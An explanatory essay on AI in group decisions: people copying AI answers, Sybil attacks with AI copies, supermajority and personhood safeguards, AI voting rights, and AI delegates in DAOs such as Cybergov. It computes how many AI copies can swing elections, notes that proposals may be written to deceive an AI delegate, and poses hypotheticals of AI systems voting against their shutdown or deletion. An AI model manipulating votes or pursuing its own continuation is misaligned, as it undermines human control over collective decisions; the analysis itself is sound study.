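An AI system with no vote can affect decisions as much as one with several votes if people copy its answers. Suppose the nine people keep all their seats, but each adopts the AI's answer a third of the time and otherwise votes on their own judgement. The board is then right 80% of the time if the AI is right 80% of the time, and 60% of the time if the AI is right half the time. Giving the AI three of the nine seats produces almost the same results, because on average three of the nine votes copy the AI's answer.

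*First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation* (Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of copying with an opinion-leader model, which social choice theorists have used since the 1980s to describe voters who follow a prominent figure. Each person first forms an opinion. The AI then announces its choice, and each person either copies it, with probability π, or keeps their original opinion. The option with the most votes wins. The model assumes that people form their original opinions independently and are, on average, more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one. The difference between those two probabilities is the reliability gap.

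The paper takes a formula from *To Lead or to Be Led* (2024), an earlier voting paper by Karge and other colleagues. If its assumptions hold, the formula gives a minimum for the group's accuracy. In the newer paper's example, 50 people choose among three options with a reliability gap of 0.3. Without the AI, the minimum is about 0.79. If each person copies the AI with probability 0.1 and the AI is right only 20% of the time, the minimum drops to 0.16.

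Bad advice from the AI can lower the group's accuracy much less than it lowers the guarantee, because a worst-case bound can be far below the usual success rate. Suppose each of the 50 people chooses the right option 53% of the time and each wrong option 23% of the time, a gap of 0.3. The group's success rate is then over 98% without the AI and about 91% with it.

The first bound also falls when the AI is always right. This can't reflect a real loss of accuracy, because copying a right answer only adds votes to it. Karge and colleagues attribute the fall to the way the bound is derived. The 2024 paper derived it for a voting system in which people can approve several options, and the worst case allows for an AI that approves the wrong options along with the right one. Copying such an AI never increases the right option's lead.

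Their follow-up, *When AI Influence Helps or Hurts*, derives a new bound in which the AI backs exactly one option. Applying both formulas to the same example, with 10% copying, shows how much this matters:

| AI advice | First guarantee | Second guarantee | Actual success rate in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.79 | over 0.98 |
| Right 20% of the time | 0.16 | 0.47 | about 0.91 |
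| Always right | 0.68 | 0.93 | over 0.99 |

With the second bound, good advice can raise the guarantee. In the paper's example, the guarantee rises from 0.79 to 0.83 when people copy an AI 5% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time.

The model's most useful result may be its limit on how much members of a large group can copy the AI before the group's accuracy depends on it. If the AI backs a wrong option, the right option's average lead, as a share of the votes, shrinks from the reliability gap Δ to Δ(1−π) − π. The lead stays positive only if the copying rate π is below Δ/(1+Δ). For a yes-or-no question on which people are right 60% of the time, Δ is 0.2 and the limit is one in six. A large enough group will almost always be right if π is below the limit, even when the AI is wrong. Once π exceeds the limit, a large group is right only when the AI is, so it is no more accurate than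 the AI.

Even when people copy the AI far less often than the limit allows, their errors are correlated. Karge shows that if the AI is as accurate as the people, the correlation between any two people's errors is π². Copying 10% of the time produces a correlation of only 0.01, but by the formula even a million people are equivalent to at most 100 independent votes. Their majority can still be almost certain to be right, because the AI's mistakes reduce the share of correct votes without pushing it below half.

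### Advice and votes compared

The opinion-leader model assumes that people copy the AI as often when it is wrong as when it is right. People are a little more selective than this, but they also ignore a lot of good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person, the person switched to its answer 34% of the time if the AI was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong.

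Berger and colleagues compared giving a person AI advice with having a person and the AI judge each case separately, with a second person deciding if they disagree. The second arrangement amounts to a majority vote among two people and an AI. The vote was right 4.45 percentage points more often than a person with AI advice. Part of the advantage may come from the extra person, who was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. When the AI was right, which was 77% of the time, voting beat advice by about 10 points, but when the AI was wrong, voting did about 12 points worse. On these figures, advice would be more accurate than voting if the AI were right less than about half the time.

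AI advice can make people's errors less alike. In *Tool and Trainer?*, people who had AI help while diagnosing were more accurate, and their remaining errors overlapped less. A score for common errors fell from 47 to 26, and majority voting then improved their results more than it did for people without AI. One plausible explanation is that the AI corrected mistakes many people would have made, leaving mistakes peculiar to each person. The opinion-leader model excludes this possibility because its AI can only replace a person's opinion, not inform it.

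Mixed groups do best when people and AI get different questions wrong. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* found that groups combining physicians and language models made more accurate diagnoses than groups of only physicians or only models. When the models missed the correct diagnosis, a physician often supplied it.

When an AI is more accurate than people, combining the two can give worse results than using the AI alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments. On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone. But where the AI was more accurate than the people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by about half a standard deviation. Where the people were more accurate, the combination did better than the people alone by a similar amount. Most of this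 research concerns people using AI advice, so the findings may not apply to groups that vote.

The accuracy an AI needs depends on the majority it would overturn. If four independent people who are each right 60% of the time vote one way and two vote the other, the odds that the four are right are 1.5² (2.25) to 1, a probability of 69%. An AI bloc that overrides them improves those decisions only if it is right more than 69% of the time. For a five-to-one split, the threshold is 84%. In a large group of independent people, these thresholds would quickly approach 100%, leaving almost nothing for an AI to correct. But people share errors too, so a large human majority can be much less reliable than an equally large majority of independent people. An accurate AI whose errors are different can still improve on such a majority.

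A panel that reads medical scans can check whether an AI exceeds the threshold, because the true diagnosis usually becomes known. A sovereign wealth fund may have to wait ten years to learn how its investments turned out, and by then it will probably have replaced the model that voted on them.

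## Adding copies and false identities to an electorate

The calculations so far assume a fixed number of voters, whether nine directors or a million citizens. AI makes that assumption harder to defend, because anyone with access to a model can run another copy of it within seconds. An online group often can't tell whether a new account belongs to a new person, a copy of a model, or an existing member.

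Long before language models existed, social choice theorists studied electorates that grow, and their results are mostly discouraging for groups that can't check who their voters are. If the outcome depends on the number of votes, anyone who can create voters at will has an advantage. Under the rules that remove this advantage, votes barely affect the outcome. A group that can keep the share of false identities low can still protect itself by requiring a larger majority for any change.

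### Choosing which voters to add

In *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987) imagined an official who wants a particular candidate to win. The official knows how every registered voter will vote and knows the preferences of a fixed pool of unregistered people. The official can register a limited number of them, and everyone votes sincerely. Bartholdi and his colleagues asked how much computation it takes to determine whether some choice of new voters would make the candidate win.

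Under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first choices wins, the problem is easy. Each newcomer adds one vote to one candidate, so the official registers the preferred candidate's supporters and checks whether that candidate wins. The problem is much harder under Condorcet voting, where the winner must beat every other candidate head to head. A newcomer who ranks the official's candidate second helps that candidate against lower-ranked rivals but hurts them against the newcomer's first choice, so the official has to consider combinations of newcomers. The problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

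Later work covered other rules, including approval voting, where voters approve as many candidates as they like, and the Borda count, where candidates get points for their position on each ballot. It also covered officials who only want to stop someone from winning. *Anyone but Him* showed that blocking a candidate is easy under Condorcet voting. The official only has to find one rival whom the candidate would no longer beat, and can check the rivals one at a time. The table combines these findings with results from *Control in the Presence of Manipulators* (2013), *Probabilistic Inference of Winners in Elections by Independent Random Voters* (2021) and *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* (2024):

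| Voting rule | Adding voters to elect a candidate | Adding voters to block a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Easy | Easy |
| Condorcet | Hard | Easy |
| Approval | Hard | Easy |
| Borda | Hard | Easy |

If each voter must approve the same number of candidates, electing someone is easy when that number is three or less and hard when it is four or more.

This hardness is not reliable protection. Bartholdi and colleagues point out that NP-completeness concerns the worst cases among large elections, and a typical election may be easy to control. A more basic problem is that an official who can add AI copies no longer has to pick from a fixed pool of voters. Whoever runs the copies decides how they vote, so every copy can rank the desired candidate first and help against every rival at once.

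The number of copies needed is then one more than the margin of the candidate's worst head-to-head defeat. In the nine-voter example from the first section, A loses to B and to C by one vote each, so two copies that rank A first make A the Condorcet winner. C loses to B by three votes, so C needs four copies.

Turnout figures may not reveal the extra votes. *Computational Analysis of Electoral Control in Single- and Multiwinner Elections* (Zorn, 2025) studies officials who remove as many voters as they add. This could conceal the tampering because the electorate stays the same size. An AI system that takes over abandoned accounts would have a similar effect.

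### When extra votes backfire

Under some rules, extra votes can hurt the side that casts them. The 2023 election for Ward 8 of the Minneapolis City Council used instant runoff voting, in which voters rank the candidates and each round eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices. With three candidates left, Soren Stevenson had 3,640 first choices, Andrea Jenkins 3,591 and Terry White 668. After White was eliminated, Jenkins beat Stevenson by 3,894 votes to 3,856.

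McCune and Wilson (2024), in *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections*, calculated what would have happened if 3,000 more people had voted, all ranking White first, Jenkins second and Stevenson last. White would have had 3,668 first choices, so Jenkins would have been eliminated instead. Enough of Jenkins's supporters preferred Stevenson to White that Stevenson would have won by 5,070 to 4,680. The extra votes would have changed the winner from Jenkins, the new voters' second choice, to Stevenson, their last.

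The result depends on how many of these ballots arrive:

| Extra ballots for White, then Jenkins, then Stevenson | Winner |
|---|---|
| Up to 2,922 | Jenkins |
| 2,924 to 3,389 | Stevenson |
| 3,391 or more | White |

At the two numbers missing from the table, the result depends on how officials break a tie.

McCune and Wilson found that the same thing could have happened in 12 of 361 real instant runoff elections. In some, few extra ballots were needed. For example, in a 2022 school board race in Oakland with 26,432 voters, anywhere from 38 to 598 would have been enough. McCune and Wilson treat the paradox as hypothetical, since thousands of people with exactly the right preferences probably don't exist. Someone who can create false voters could give them those preferences, but would rarely need the paradox to elect a candidate. In Minneapolis, 39 false ballots ranking Stevenson first would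 have elected him.

The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that this kind of problem affects every rule that always elects the option that beats every other option head to head, if there is one. With at least four options and 25 voters, any such rule will sometimes give a voter a better result for staying home, which is called the no-show paradox. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, turned the question into a logical formula, had a computer search for a solution, and found that 12 voters are enough for the paradox. With four options and up to 11 voters, at least one such rule avoids it. A board of nine choosing among four options could use that rule, but if the board added three AI members, every such rule would be subject to the paradox.

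In Moulin's version, voters end up with something they like less than what they would have had by abstaining. *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (2021) distinguishes this from a stronger version, in which a candidate loses because more people ranked that candidate first. Instant runoff voting never does this, but many Condorcet rules do. For example, suppose a committee of four picks the option with the most head-to-head wins, and its members rank four options like this:

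| Member | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A | C | D |
| 2 | B | A | D | C |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | A | C | D | B |

A beats C and D by three votes to one but loses to B, which ties with C and D. A has two wins and B and C have one each, so A is chosen. Now an AI member joins and ranks them A, B, C, D. Its vote breaks both of B's ties in B's favor, and B still beats A by three to two. B now beats every other option, so adding a voter who ranks A first has made A lose.

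With two more copies of that AI member, A beats B by four to three and wins again. The paradox can make a careless attacker's copies backfire, but an attacker who can estimate the other votes can avoid this by adding enough copies. Groups can also avoid the stronger version of the paradox by using maximin or Young's rule, two of the common Condorcet rules, which are free of it according to a finding cited by Brandt and colleagues. Maximin selects the option whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad.

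### Rules that give nobody a reason to add identities

A group that can't check identities might look for a voting rule under which extra identities are useless. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) identified every rule that treats all options alike and under which nobody ever gains by casting extra votes or by staying home.

These conditions are so restrictive because they prevent a duplicate ballot from having any effect. Suppose Ann votes to scrap a parking charge, and someone then casts a second ballot identical to hers. If the second ballot made scrapping the charge more likely, Ann would have had a reason to cast it herself under a false name. If it made scrapping less likely, a second person with Ann's views would have done better to stay home than to cast it. The conditions rule out both cases. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness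 and participation*, prove that duplicate ballots have no effect under these conditions for rules that don't use chance.

If duplicate votes can't change the result, a vote of 100 to 1 must end the same way as a vote of 1 to 1. A rule that treats both options alike can only settle a vote of 1 to 1 by tossing a coin, so it must also toss a coin when the vote is 100 to 1.

With more than two options, the most responsive rule that Conitzer's conditions allow draws two of them at random. If every voter prefers the same one of the two, it wins. Otherwise a coin toss decides. Suppose all 100 members of a club rank A first, B second and C third. The draw leaves out A a third of the time, and B then wins, although every member prefers A. If one member switches to ranking B first, A second and C third, then A and B each win half the time, although the other 99 members still rank A first.

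Bonifacio and Fioravanti show that a voting rule has to use chance if it treats all options alike and never rewards a voter for staying home or for repeating their own ballot. Conitzer also requires that a rule never reward extra ballots that differ from the voter's own. A rule can avoid chance by treating the options differently. Suppose a club needs a unanimous vote to change its rules. Copies can't help a member who wants the change, because one opponent is enough to block it. They can't help an opponent either, since the opponent's own vote already blocks it. But few groups would accept a rule that gives every member a veto.

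Another approach is to make extra votes expensive. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) assumes that each extra vote costs a fraction c of what winning is worth to the voter. With two options that both have some votes, the best rule gives the leading option a chance of winning equal to ½ plus c times its lead, up to a maximum of 1. If c is 0.15, a lead of two votes gives an 80% chance and a lead of four makes victory certain. One more vote raises the chance by at most c, which is what the vote costs, so nobody gains by casting it. In a large group the lead is usually big enough to make the result certain, so the rule almost always picks the majority's choice.

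This works badly if voters can pool their costs. When the vote is tied two to two and c is 0.15, two allies can each buy one more vote and raise their chance of winning from 50% to 80%, a gain of 0.30 for each at a cost of 0.15. A rule that resists such pooling has to respond far less to the votes. If c is 0.1 and each voter has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of preferring a given option, a very large group using that rule would choose against its majority's preference at least 40% of the time.

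Cheap AI labour weakens even the version without pooling. In 2008 Wagman and Conitzer could suggest that each extra identity required the effort of opening another email account and solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Suppose software can open an account for one cent and winning is worth $10,000 to somebody. Then c is one millionth, and a result is certain only if the lead is at least 500,000 votes.

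### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting is especially sensitive to split identities because of how it prices votes. The statistician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl developed it to let people express how much they care about an issue. Members buy votes with credits, and the price is the square of the number of votes, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. Since the tenth vote alone costs 19 credits, people have a reason to buy many votes only on the issues that matter most to them.

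The rising price applies to each identity separately. Ten votes cost 100 credits through one identity but only 10 credits through ten identities that buy one vote each. In general, m identities that share the purchase equally pay 1/m of the price, and a fixed budget buys √m times as many votes:

| Identities | Price of ten votes | Votes that 100 credits buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 50 | 14 |
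| 5 | 20 | 22 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 |

If each identity also receives its own 100 credits, ten identities can cast 100 votes.

Whether quadratic voting makes extra accounts more of a problem depends on the rule it replaces. With one vote per account, someone with ten accounts already gets ten times as many votes as someone with one, so a club that gives credits to each account is no more vulnerable if it switches to quadratic voting. In a DAO where votes are proportional to tokens, splitting 100 tokens among ten accounts still gives 100 votes. This protects the DAO from Sybils, but it also gives wealthy holders more votes. If the DAO adopted quadratic voting to reduce the power of large holders, they could recover some of it by opening more accounts, which AI agents could run cheaply.

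### A supermajority that allows for Sybils

If a group can't identify every Sybil but knows roughly what share of its voters are Sybils, it can set its majority threshold to compensate. In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) set two requirements for a vote on changing the status quo. The first, safety, is that Sybils can't push through a change that most genuine voters don't want. The second, liveness, is that genuine voters can still make a change if enough of them agree, however the Sybils vote.

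Let σ be the share of all votes that Sybils cast, and assume that every genuine voter takes part. The worst case for safety is that all the Sybils vote for the change. They contribute σ, and half of the genuine voters contribute (1 − σ)/2. The total is

σ + (1 − σ)/2 = 1/2 + σ/2.

A change that needs more than this share of the votes can pass only if more than half of the genuine voters support it. With any lower threshold, the Sybils could pass a change that most genuine voters oppose.

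The worst case for liveness, the genuine voters' ability to pass a change, is that all the Sybils vote against it. If Sybils are a share σ of the electorate, the genuine voters' share of 1 − σ exceeds the required 1/2 + σ/2 only when σ is below one third. At one third or above, the Sybils can block any change, even if every genuine voter supports it.

Suppose an online association has 1,000 votes, 200 of them from Sybils. Under simple majority, the Sybils and 301 of the 800 people could pass a change that the other 499 people oppose. With σ at 20%, the threshold becomes 60%, so a change needs more than 600 votes. If the Sybils all support it, more than 400 people, a majority, must support it too. If the Sybils all oppose it, more than 600 of the 800 people, or more than 75%, must support it.

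| Share of Sybils | Share of all votes needed | Share of people needed if every Sybil opposes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.5% | 55% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% |
| One third | 66.7% | Impossible |

The drawback of the safeguard therefore grows steeply. The safeguard also protects the people only from changes they don't want. In the association with 20% Sybils, a change that 70% of the people want can still fail, which distorts the decision relative to their wishes. Under simple majority, the change would have passed because the 560 people in favor would have outvoted everyone else.

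Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad the status quo is. Shapiro and Talmon (2019) argue in *Reality-Aware Social Choice* that the status quo should always be among the options, since otherwise whoever writes the list can force a change that most voters don't want. In their example with nine voters, the most popular of three proposed changes has four first choices, but five voters prefer the status quo. This is a good reason to put the status quo on the ballot, but a weaker reason to give it an extra advantage, especially when doing nothing is harmful. If a budget is about to expire, for example, an attacker who can only block decisions may still achieve their aim by preventing a new one from passing.

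The same arithmetic applies to AI members with legitimate seats if the group wants human members to control any change. Three AI copies on a board of nine have one third of the votes. A threshold above two thirds requires seven votes, so the copies need four of the six people to pass anything, but they can block anything by voting together. With two copies and seven people, the threshold can be six votes. The copies then need four of the seven people to pass a change, and six people can pass one without the copies.

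A group also has to know σ. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters, for instance by looking at their Facebook profiles, and adding a margin for error. If a group checks 400 accounts and finds 40 fakes, the estimate is 10%, and a margin of about three percentage points covers most of the sampling error. The margin doesn't cover fakes that the checkers mistook for people, which are probably becoming more common as AI systems get better at writing plausible profiles. If a group assumes 10% and the true share is 20%, its threshold of 55% lets the Sybils pass a change with the support of only 44% of the real people.

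A group voting on a number, such as a membership fee, can protect the status quo by adding imaginary votes for it. Suppose the current fee is 100, and 80 people and 20 Sybils each name a fee. The group adds 20 votes for 100 and adopts the median of all the votes. If most people want a modest increase and the Sybils all name an enormous one, the imaginary votes cancel the Sybils' votes, and the result is the median of what the people wanted. If the Sybils instead name zero, the result falls between the current fee and the people's median.

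### Abstention

The one-third limit assumes that every person votes. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption but still assumes that every Sybil votes, which is the worst case. Let μ be the share of all registered voters who are real people but don't vote.

The abstainers might all oppose the change. To be safe against this, a change needs the support of voters who make up more than half of all the people, including those who stayed home. Adding the Sybils gives the same threshold as before, 1/2 + σ/2, but now as a share of everyone registered. The people who vote make up only 1 − σ − μ of that total. They can pass a change only if

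1 − σ − μ > 1/2 + σ/2, or equivalently 3σ + 2μ < 1.

With 20% Sybils, people can pass a change against the Sybils only if fewer than 20% of the registered voters are people who abstain. If 100 people in the association of 1,000 stay home, more than 600 of the other 700, or 86%, must agree to the change. If 200 stay home, the remaining 600 can't pass it even if they all agree, because it needs more than 600 votes. Meir and colleagues give 20% Sybils and 20% abstainers as an example that satisfies their condition, but it falls exactly on the boundary and so fails.

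If abstainers instead hold much the same views as the people who vote, a majority of those voters represents a majority of everyone, and the condition relaxes to 3σ + μ < 1. This means that Sybils must cast less than a third of the votes. With 20% Sybils, abstention must now be below 40%. If 200 people in the association abstain, a change needs more than 500 of the 800 votes cast.

The choice between these assumptions matters most when turnout is low, as it often is online. Meir and colleagues cite a participatory budgeting programme in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. If abstainers could hold any views at all, no rule could be both safe and live there, even without a single Sybil, because far fewer than half of the eligible people voted. If the abstainers resembled the roughly 4,800 voters, a suitable threshold would work against up to about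 2,400 Sybils. Voters in such programmes are unlikely to be a random sample of those eligible, so the real situation probably lies between these two assumptions.

An AI delegate that votes faithfully for someone who would otherwise not have voted reduces μ, which lets the group tolerate more Sybils or pass changes with a smaller share of the people. A delegate that votes in ways its owner wouldn't is closer to a Sybil, even though it votes under a real person's name.

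### Proofs of personhood

A group can try to keep Sybils out, instead of compensating for them, by requiring proof of personhood. Such a proof shows that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account in the same system. It need not reveal who the person is. For example, cryptography can let someone with an ordinary identity document prove that the document is valid and that they haven't voted yet, without showing the name on it.

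Other methods don't rely on a government. World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman, scans people's irises and checks that each new iris is different from those already enrolled. The computer scientist Bryan Ford has proposed gatherings held at the same time in many places, where everyone present gets one token, since nobody can attend two at once. Some systems ask existing members to vouch for new ones. Vouching is cheap to run, but it lets a group of dishonest members vouch for people who don't exist.

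Checking for uniqueness is harder than checking that someone is human, because each newcomer has to be compared with everyone already enrolled. Suppose a scanner matches two different people once in a million comparisons. In a system with ten million members, each honest newcomer would falsely match about ten of them and be turned away. A looser test would admit more people but also let some enrol twice. Excluding real people distorts the result of a vote just as extra votes do.

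Even a perfect proof of personhood shows only that a person holds the account, not that the person decided how to vote. A verified member can let an AI model fill in every ballot, or sell access to the account to someone who controls a thousand others. If 300 of an association's 1,000 verified members let one model fill in their ballots, estimating σ by sampling accounts would still give zero.

Requiring people to vote in person would stop others from using their accounts, but not from telling them what to write. Few groups would want to forbid advice, and a person who reads a model's recommendation and agrees with it has decided for themselves. Proofs of personhood limit how many votes one actor can fabricate, so anyone who wants more must get them from real people, who may refuse or change their minds.

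### AI systems with a claim to vote

All these safeguards assume that an AI system's vote should count only if it is cast on behalf of a person. That assumption would be wrong if some AI systems had interests of their own, meaning that things could go well or badly for them in a way that matters morally. Nobody knows whether any present system has such interests, and philosophers disagree about what would settle the question.

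The argument for giving such systems a vote starts from the principle, accepted in some form by many democratic theorists, that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. This principle has no biological requirement. A law on whether companies may delete, retrain or copy AI systems would affect those systems at least as much as anyone else, so if they have interests, the principle seems to give them a say.

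One difficulty is that the principle is very broad. The political theorist Robert Goodin has argued that taking it seriously would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Democracies instead leave children, foreigners and future generations without a vote on laws that affect them, and expect others to look after their interests. AI systems could be represented in the same way, by a human guardian or an ombudsman. But adults who were told that others would represent them have often found that they were represented badly, which was one of the main arguments for extending the vote to women.

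A model provider can also train a system to have almost any preferences, including ones that suit the provider, and then make many copies of it. Parents influence how their children vote, but they can't choose their children's opinions or create a million more voters who share them. A system might therefore have real interests and still cast votes that serve someone else's. Its statement that it wants a vote is weak evidence that it has interests, since training could have produced the same statement in a system with none.

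Copying creates a problem even if none of this applies. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman point out that the rule of one person, one vote fails when someone can mass-produce voters who will reliably support a cause. Suppose one AI system gets a vote in a city of a million people, and the number of its copies doubles every day. After twenty days there are more than a million copies. If each copy has interests, none of them is a Sybil, and each has the same claim to a vote as the original. The city can't combine equal votes for everyone, unrestricted copying and a meaningful say for its human residents.

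It could restrict copying, for example by licensing the creation of new voters or making them wait to vote. Human populations rarely grow fast enough to swamp an election, and new citizens born in a country usually wait eighteen years before they can vote. A similar wait for AI systems would delay the problem but not prevent it, since someone could create a billion copies and wait.

The city could also give up equal votes, for example by giving each lineage a single vote, shared by all the copies descended from one system. Making more copies would then not add votes. This seems reasonable for recent copies, which agree about almost everything. By the formula for the effective number of votes, a thousand of them count as barely more than one.

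That calculation measures how much information the votes contain, which does little to settle who deserves one. Twins who always agree get two votes, because each has a life that the result affects. Copies may also become less alike as they have different experiences, and after ten years a shared vote could be as unfair to them as a single vote would be to a human family. Giving each lineage one vote requires a definition of a lineage. If a slightly retrained model counts as a new lineage, a provider can produce a thousand lineages as easily as a thousand copies.

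Another possibility is to give AI systems as a group a fixed share of the votes, such as 20%, however many of them there are. People would keep a majority of the votes, but the systems that copy themselves fastest would take over the AI share, so a city would probably need a lineage rule as well. The percentage is also hard to justify. If there were ten AI systems with interests, 20% of a city's votes would be far too much, and if there were ten billion, it might be far too little. A city could instead require separate majorities of people and of AI systems for laws that affect both. Neither group could then outvote the other, but either could block a law, which again favours the status quo.

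If AI systems are entitled to vote, they can change an outcome without distorting it. Suppose a town of 100 people and 20 AI systems votes on whether to switch off its computing centre at night. The people favour the proposal by 55 to 45, but all 20 systems oppose it, so it fails by 65 to 55. The AI votes distorted the decision if it should reflect only the people's wishes, but if it should reflect the wishes of everyone entitled to vote, leaving out the AI systems would have been the distortion. Women's votes have also changed election results, and few people would now call those results distorted.

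How to judge the Sybil safeguard also depends on whether the AI systems have interests. Treating the 20 systems as Sybils would put σ at one sixth and require more than 70 of the 120 votes for any change. Suppose the town votes on giving AI systems a month's notice before deletion, and all the systems and 45 of the people are in favour. The proposal wins 65 votes to 55 but fails because it falls short of the threshold. If the systems have no interests, the safeguard has correctly protected the wishes of 55 of the 100 people. If they do have interests, it has let a minority of the town's voters overrule the majority on a matter of life and death for some of those voters.

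## How faithfully an AI delegate votes for a person

People have good reasons to want an AI delegate. Californians had to decide ten statewide propositions in November 2024, according to Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*. Turnout in most DAOs is below 10 to 20%, according to Shreves' *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*. If holders vote only 15% of a DAO's tokens, anyone with just over half of those can control the result.

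Delegates could fill this gap if they could predict what their owners want. So far, AI models have predicted people's votes well in two-party elections but badly when voters choose from a long list of options.

### From a person's views to a cast vote

A delegate has to learn its owner's views, read the proposal, choose a vote, and then cast it or report back. Information can be lost at each step, as Cybergov illustrates. Cybergov votes on proposals in Polkadot, a blockchain network whose token holders decide how to spend a shared treasury. A developer who posts as Karim runs it, and the Web3 Foundation, which supports Polkadot, has delegated votes to it.

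Cybergov skips the first step of collecting its delegators' views. Karim's *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5* describes three language models with fixed instructions. One is instructed to favour Polkadot's long-term growth, another the health of its treasury and developer community, and the third its security and decentralisation. Delegating to Cybergov is therefore like voting for a party, since the delegator accepts a general programme and has no say on individual proposals.

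Other AI delegates get a little more information about what people want. Blockful's *Exploring AI Potential in DAO Governance* offers members of ENS DAO, which runs a naming system for blockchain accounts, a choice of delegates with openly stated biases, such as one that favours open-source software and other public goods. Members can also write their own instructions, but Blockful's example is only two sentences long, so the model has to guess its owner's views on anything those sentences don't cover.

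DeGov's agent, which also votes in ENS DAO, decides by weighing a poll on X (40%), the comments there (30%) and the votes already cast (30%), according to DeGov's *Agent Voting* (2025). It backs the majority's choice, or abstains if these signals conflict sharply. It receives only the poll's totals, according to DeGov's *FAQs* (2025), so it can't tell whether the people who delegated to it took part. If a delegator disagrees with the majority, the agent will either abstain or vote against them.

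The second step, reading the proposal, misses whatever is not in the text. *Cybergov V0*, Karim's technical account, explains that the system checks for new proposals every hour, and that a separate model extracts the main points before the three voting models see them. The system ignores linked documents because their contents can change after the vote, and it abstains if a proposal relies heavily on them. It can also miss corrections made after it reads a proposal. Karim wanted it to wait a day or two before reading, but hadn't switched on the delay at launch. A delegate that reads only the proposal can also be misled by an author who writes it to deceive an AI reader.

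Cybergov casts the vote that at least two of its three models agree on, and otherwise abstains. Karim justifies this rule with the reasoning of the jury theorem, but at the average error correlation Kohli measured, three models are equivalent to only 1.7 independent votes. The models' different instructions may reduce the correlation, but they also mean the models are answering different questions.

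Predicting a person's opinions accurately doesn't settle whether an AI delegate should follow them. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) notes that most research scores AI representatives on how well they match what people say they want. It suggests also considering AI trustees, which would act in a person's best interests even against their immediate preferences. A trustee's votes might better match the person's informed wishes, but they would be harder to check, because a vote the person dislikes could be a mistake or good judgement.

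Cybergov is strongest at the last step. It runs its models on public servers and publishes their inputs, outputs and reasons. With each vote it records a hash, a short code computed from these files that changes if anyone alters them. Anyone can therefore check which files produced a vote. Only the people it was cast for can judge whether it suited them, and many of them delegated so that they could stop paying attention. In its documentation, *Agent Delegate* (2025), DeGov promises that members "no longer need to monitor proposals".

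### How closely AI ballots match human ones

Early experiments found that AI ballots were more alike than human ones. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared the ballots of 180 students, who had chosen among 24 city projects for Zurich, with 180 ballots each from GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2. When voters could approve as many projects as they liked, the students approved anywhere from 2 to all 24, while GPT-4 mostly approved about 5. GPT-4 also strongly favoured transport projects, perhaps because its instructions described every voter as a university student.

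Telling the models about each student's district and interests brought their ballots somewhat closer to the student's. Yang and colleagues measured overlap as the number of projects on both ballots divided by the number on at least one. For GPT-4, overlap rose from 0.18 to 0.30, or about two shared choices on a five-choice ballot. Random ballots would score about 0.13. GPT-4 also followed the descriptions too closely. The students gave only about half their votes to projects in their own district or favourite category, while GPT-4 gave those projects a larger share.

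The models' choices also depended on details that should not matter. After the order of the list was reversed, LLaMA-2's ranking bore little relation to the original, yet the individual ballots still came with convincing reasons. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, made the ballots about as varied as the students' but less accurate. This added variety is random, so it doesn't represent any voter's views. A shared preference for transport also doesn't cancel out when many ballots are added up, as unrelated mistakes would.

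Models predict a person's choices better when they can learn from that person's earlier ones. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used data from Brazilian volunteers who had compared pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. Models trained on some of these choices predicted the rest better than a rule that everyone always prefers the policies of their own side's candidate, so the models had learned something about people beyond their political camp. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample of volunteers also gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone.

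Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2026) made the largest comparison in *Generative AI voting*. They created more than 50,000 simulated voters in what they call 363 real-world elections, which are actually repeated simulations of a few votes with different models, ballots and counting rules. Twenty-one are based on the US elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. The other 342 are based on a participatory budgeting campaign in the Swiss town of Aarau, in which residents voted on how to spend public money. The Aarau simulations cover both a preliminary survey with five invented projects and the real vote on 33 projects.

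Each simulated voter had the survey answers of a real one. Majumdar and colleagues then took the pairs of options where the person had preferred one to the other and measured how often the AI ballot had the same preference:

| Vote | Options | Average match with the person's ballot |
|---|---|---|
| US elections | 2 | 84.5% |
| Aarau survey | 5 | 28.0% |
| Aarau's real vote | 33 | 5.7% |

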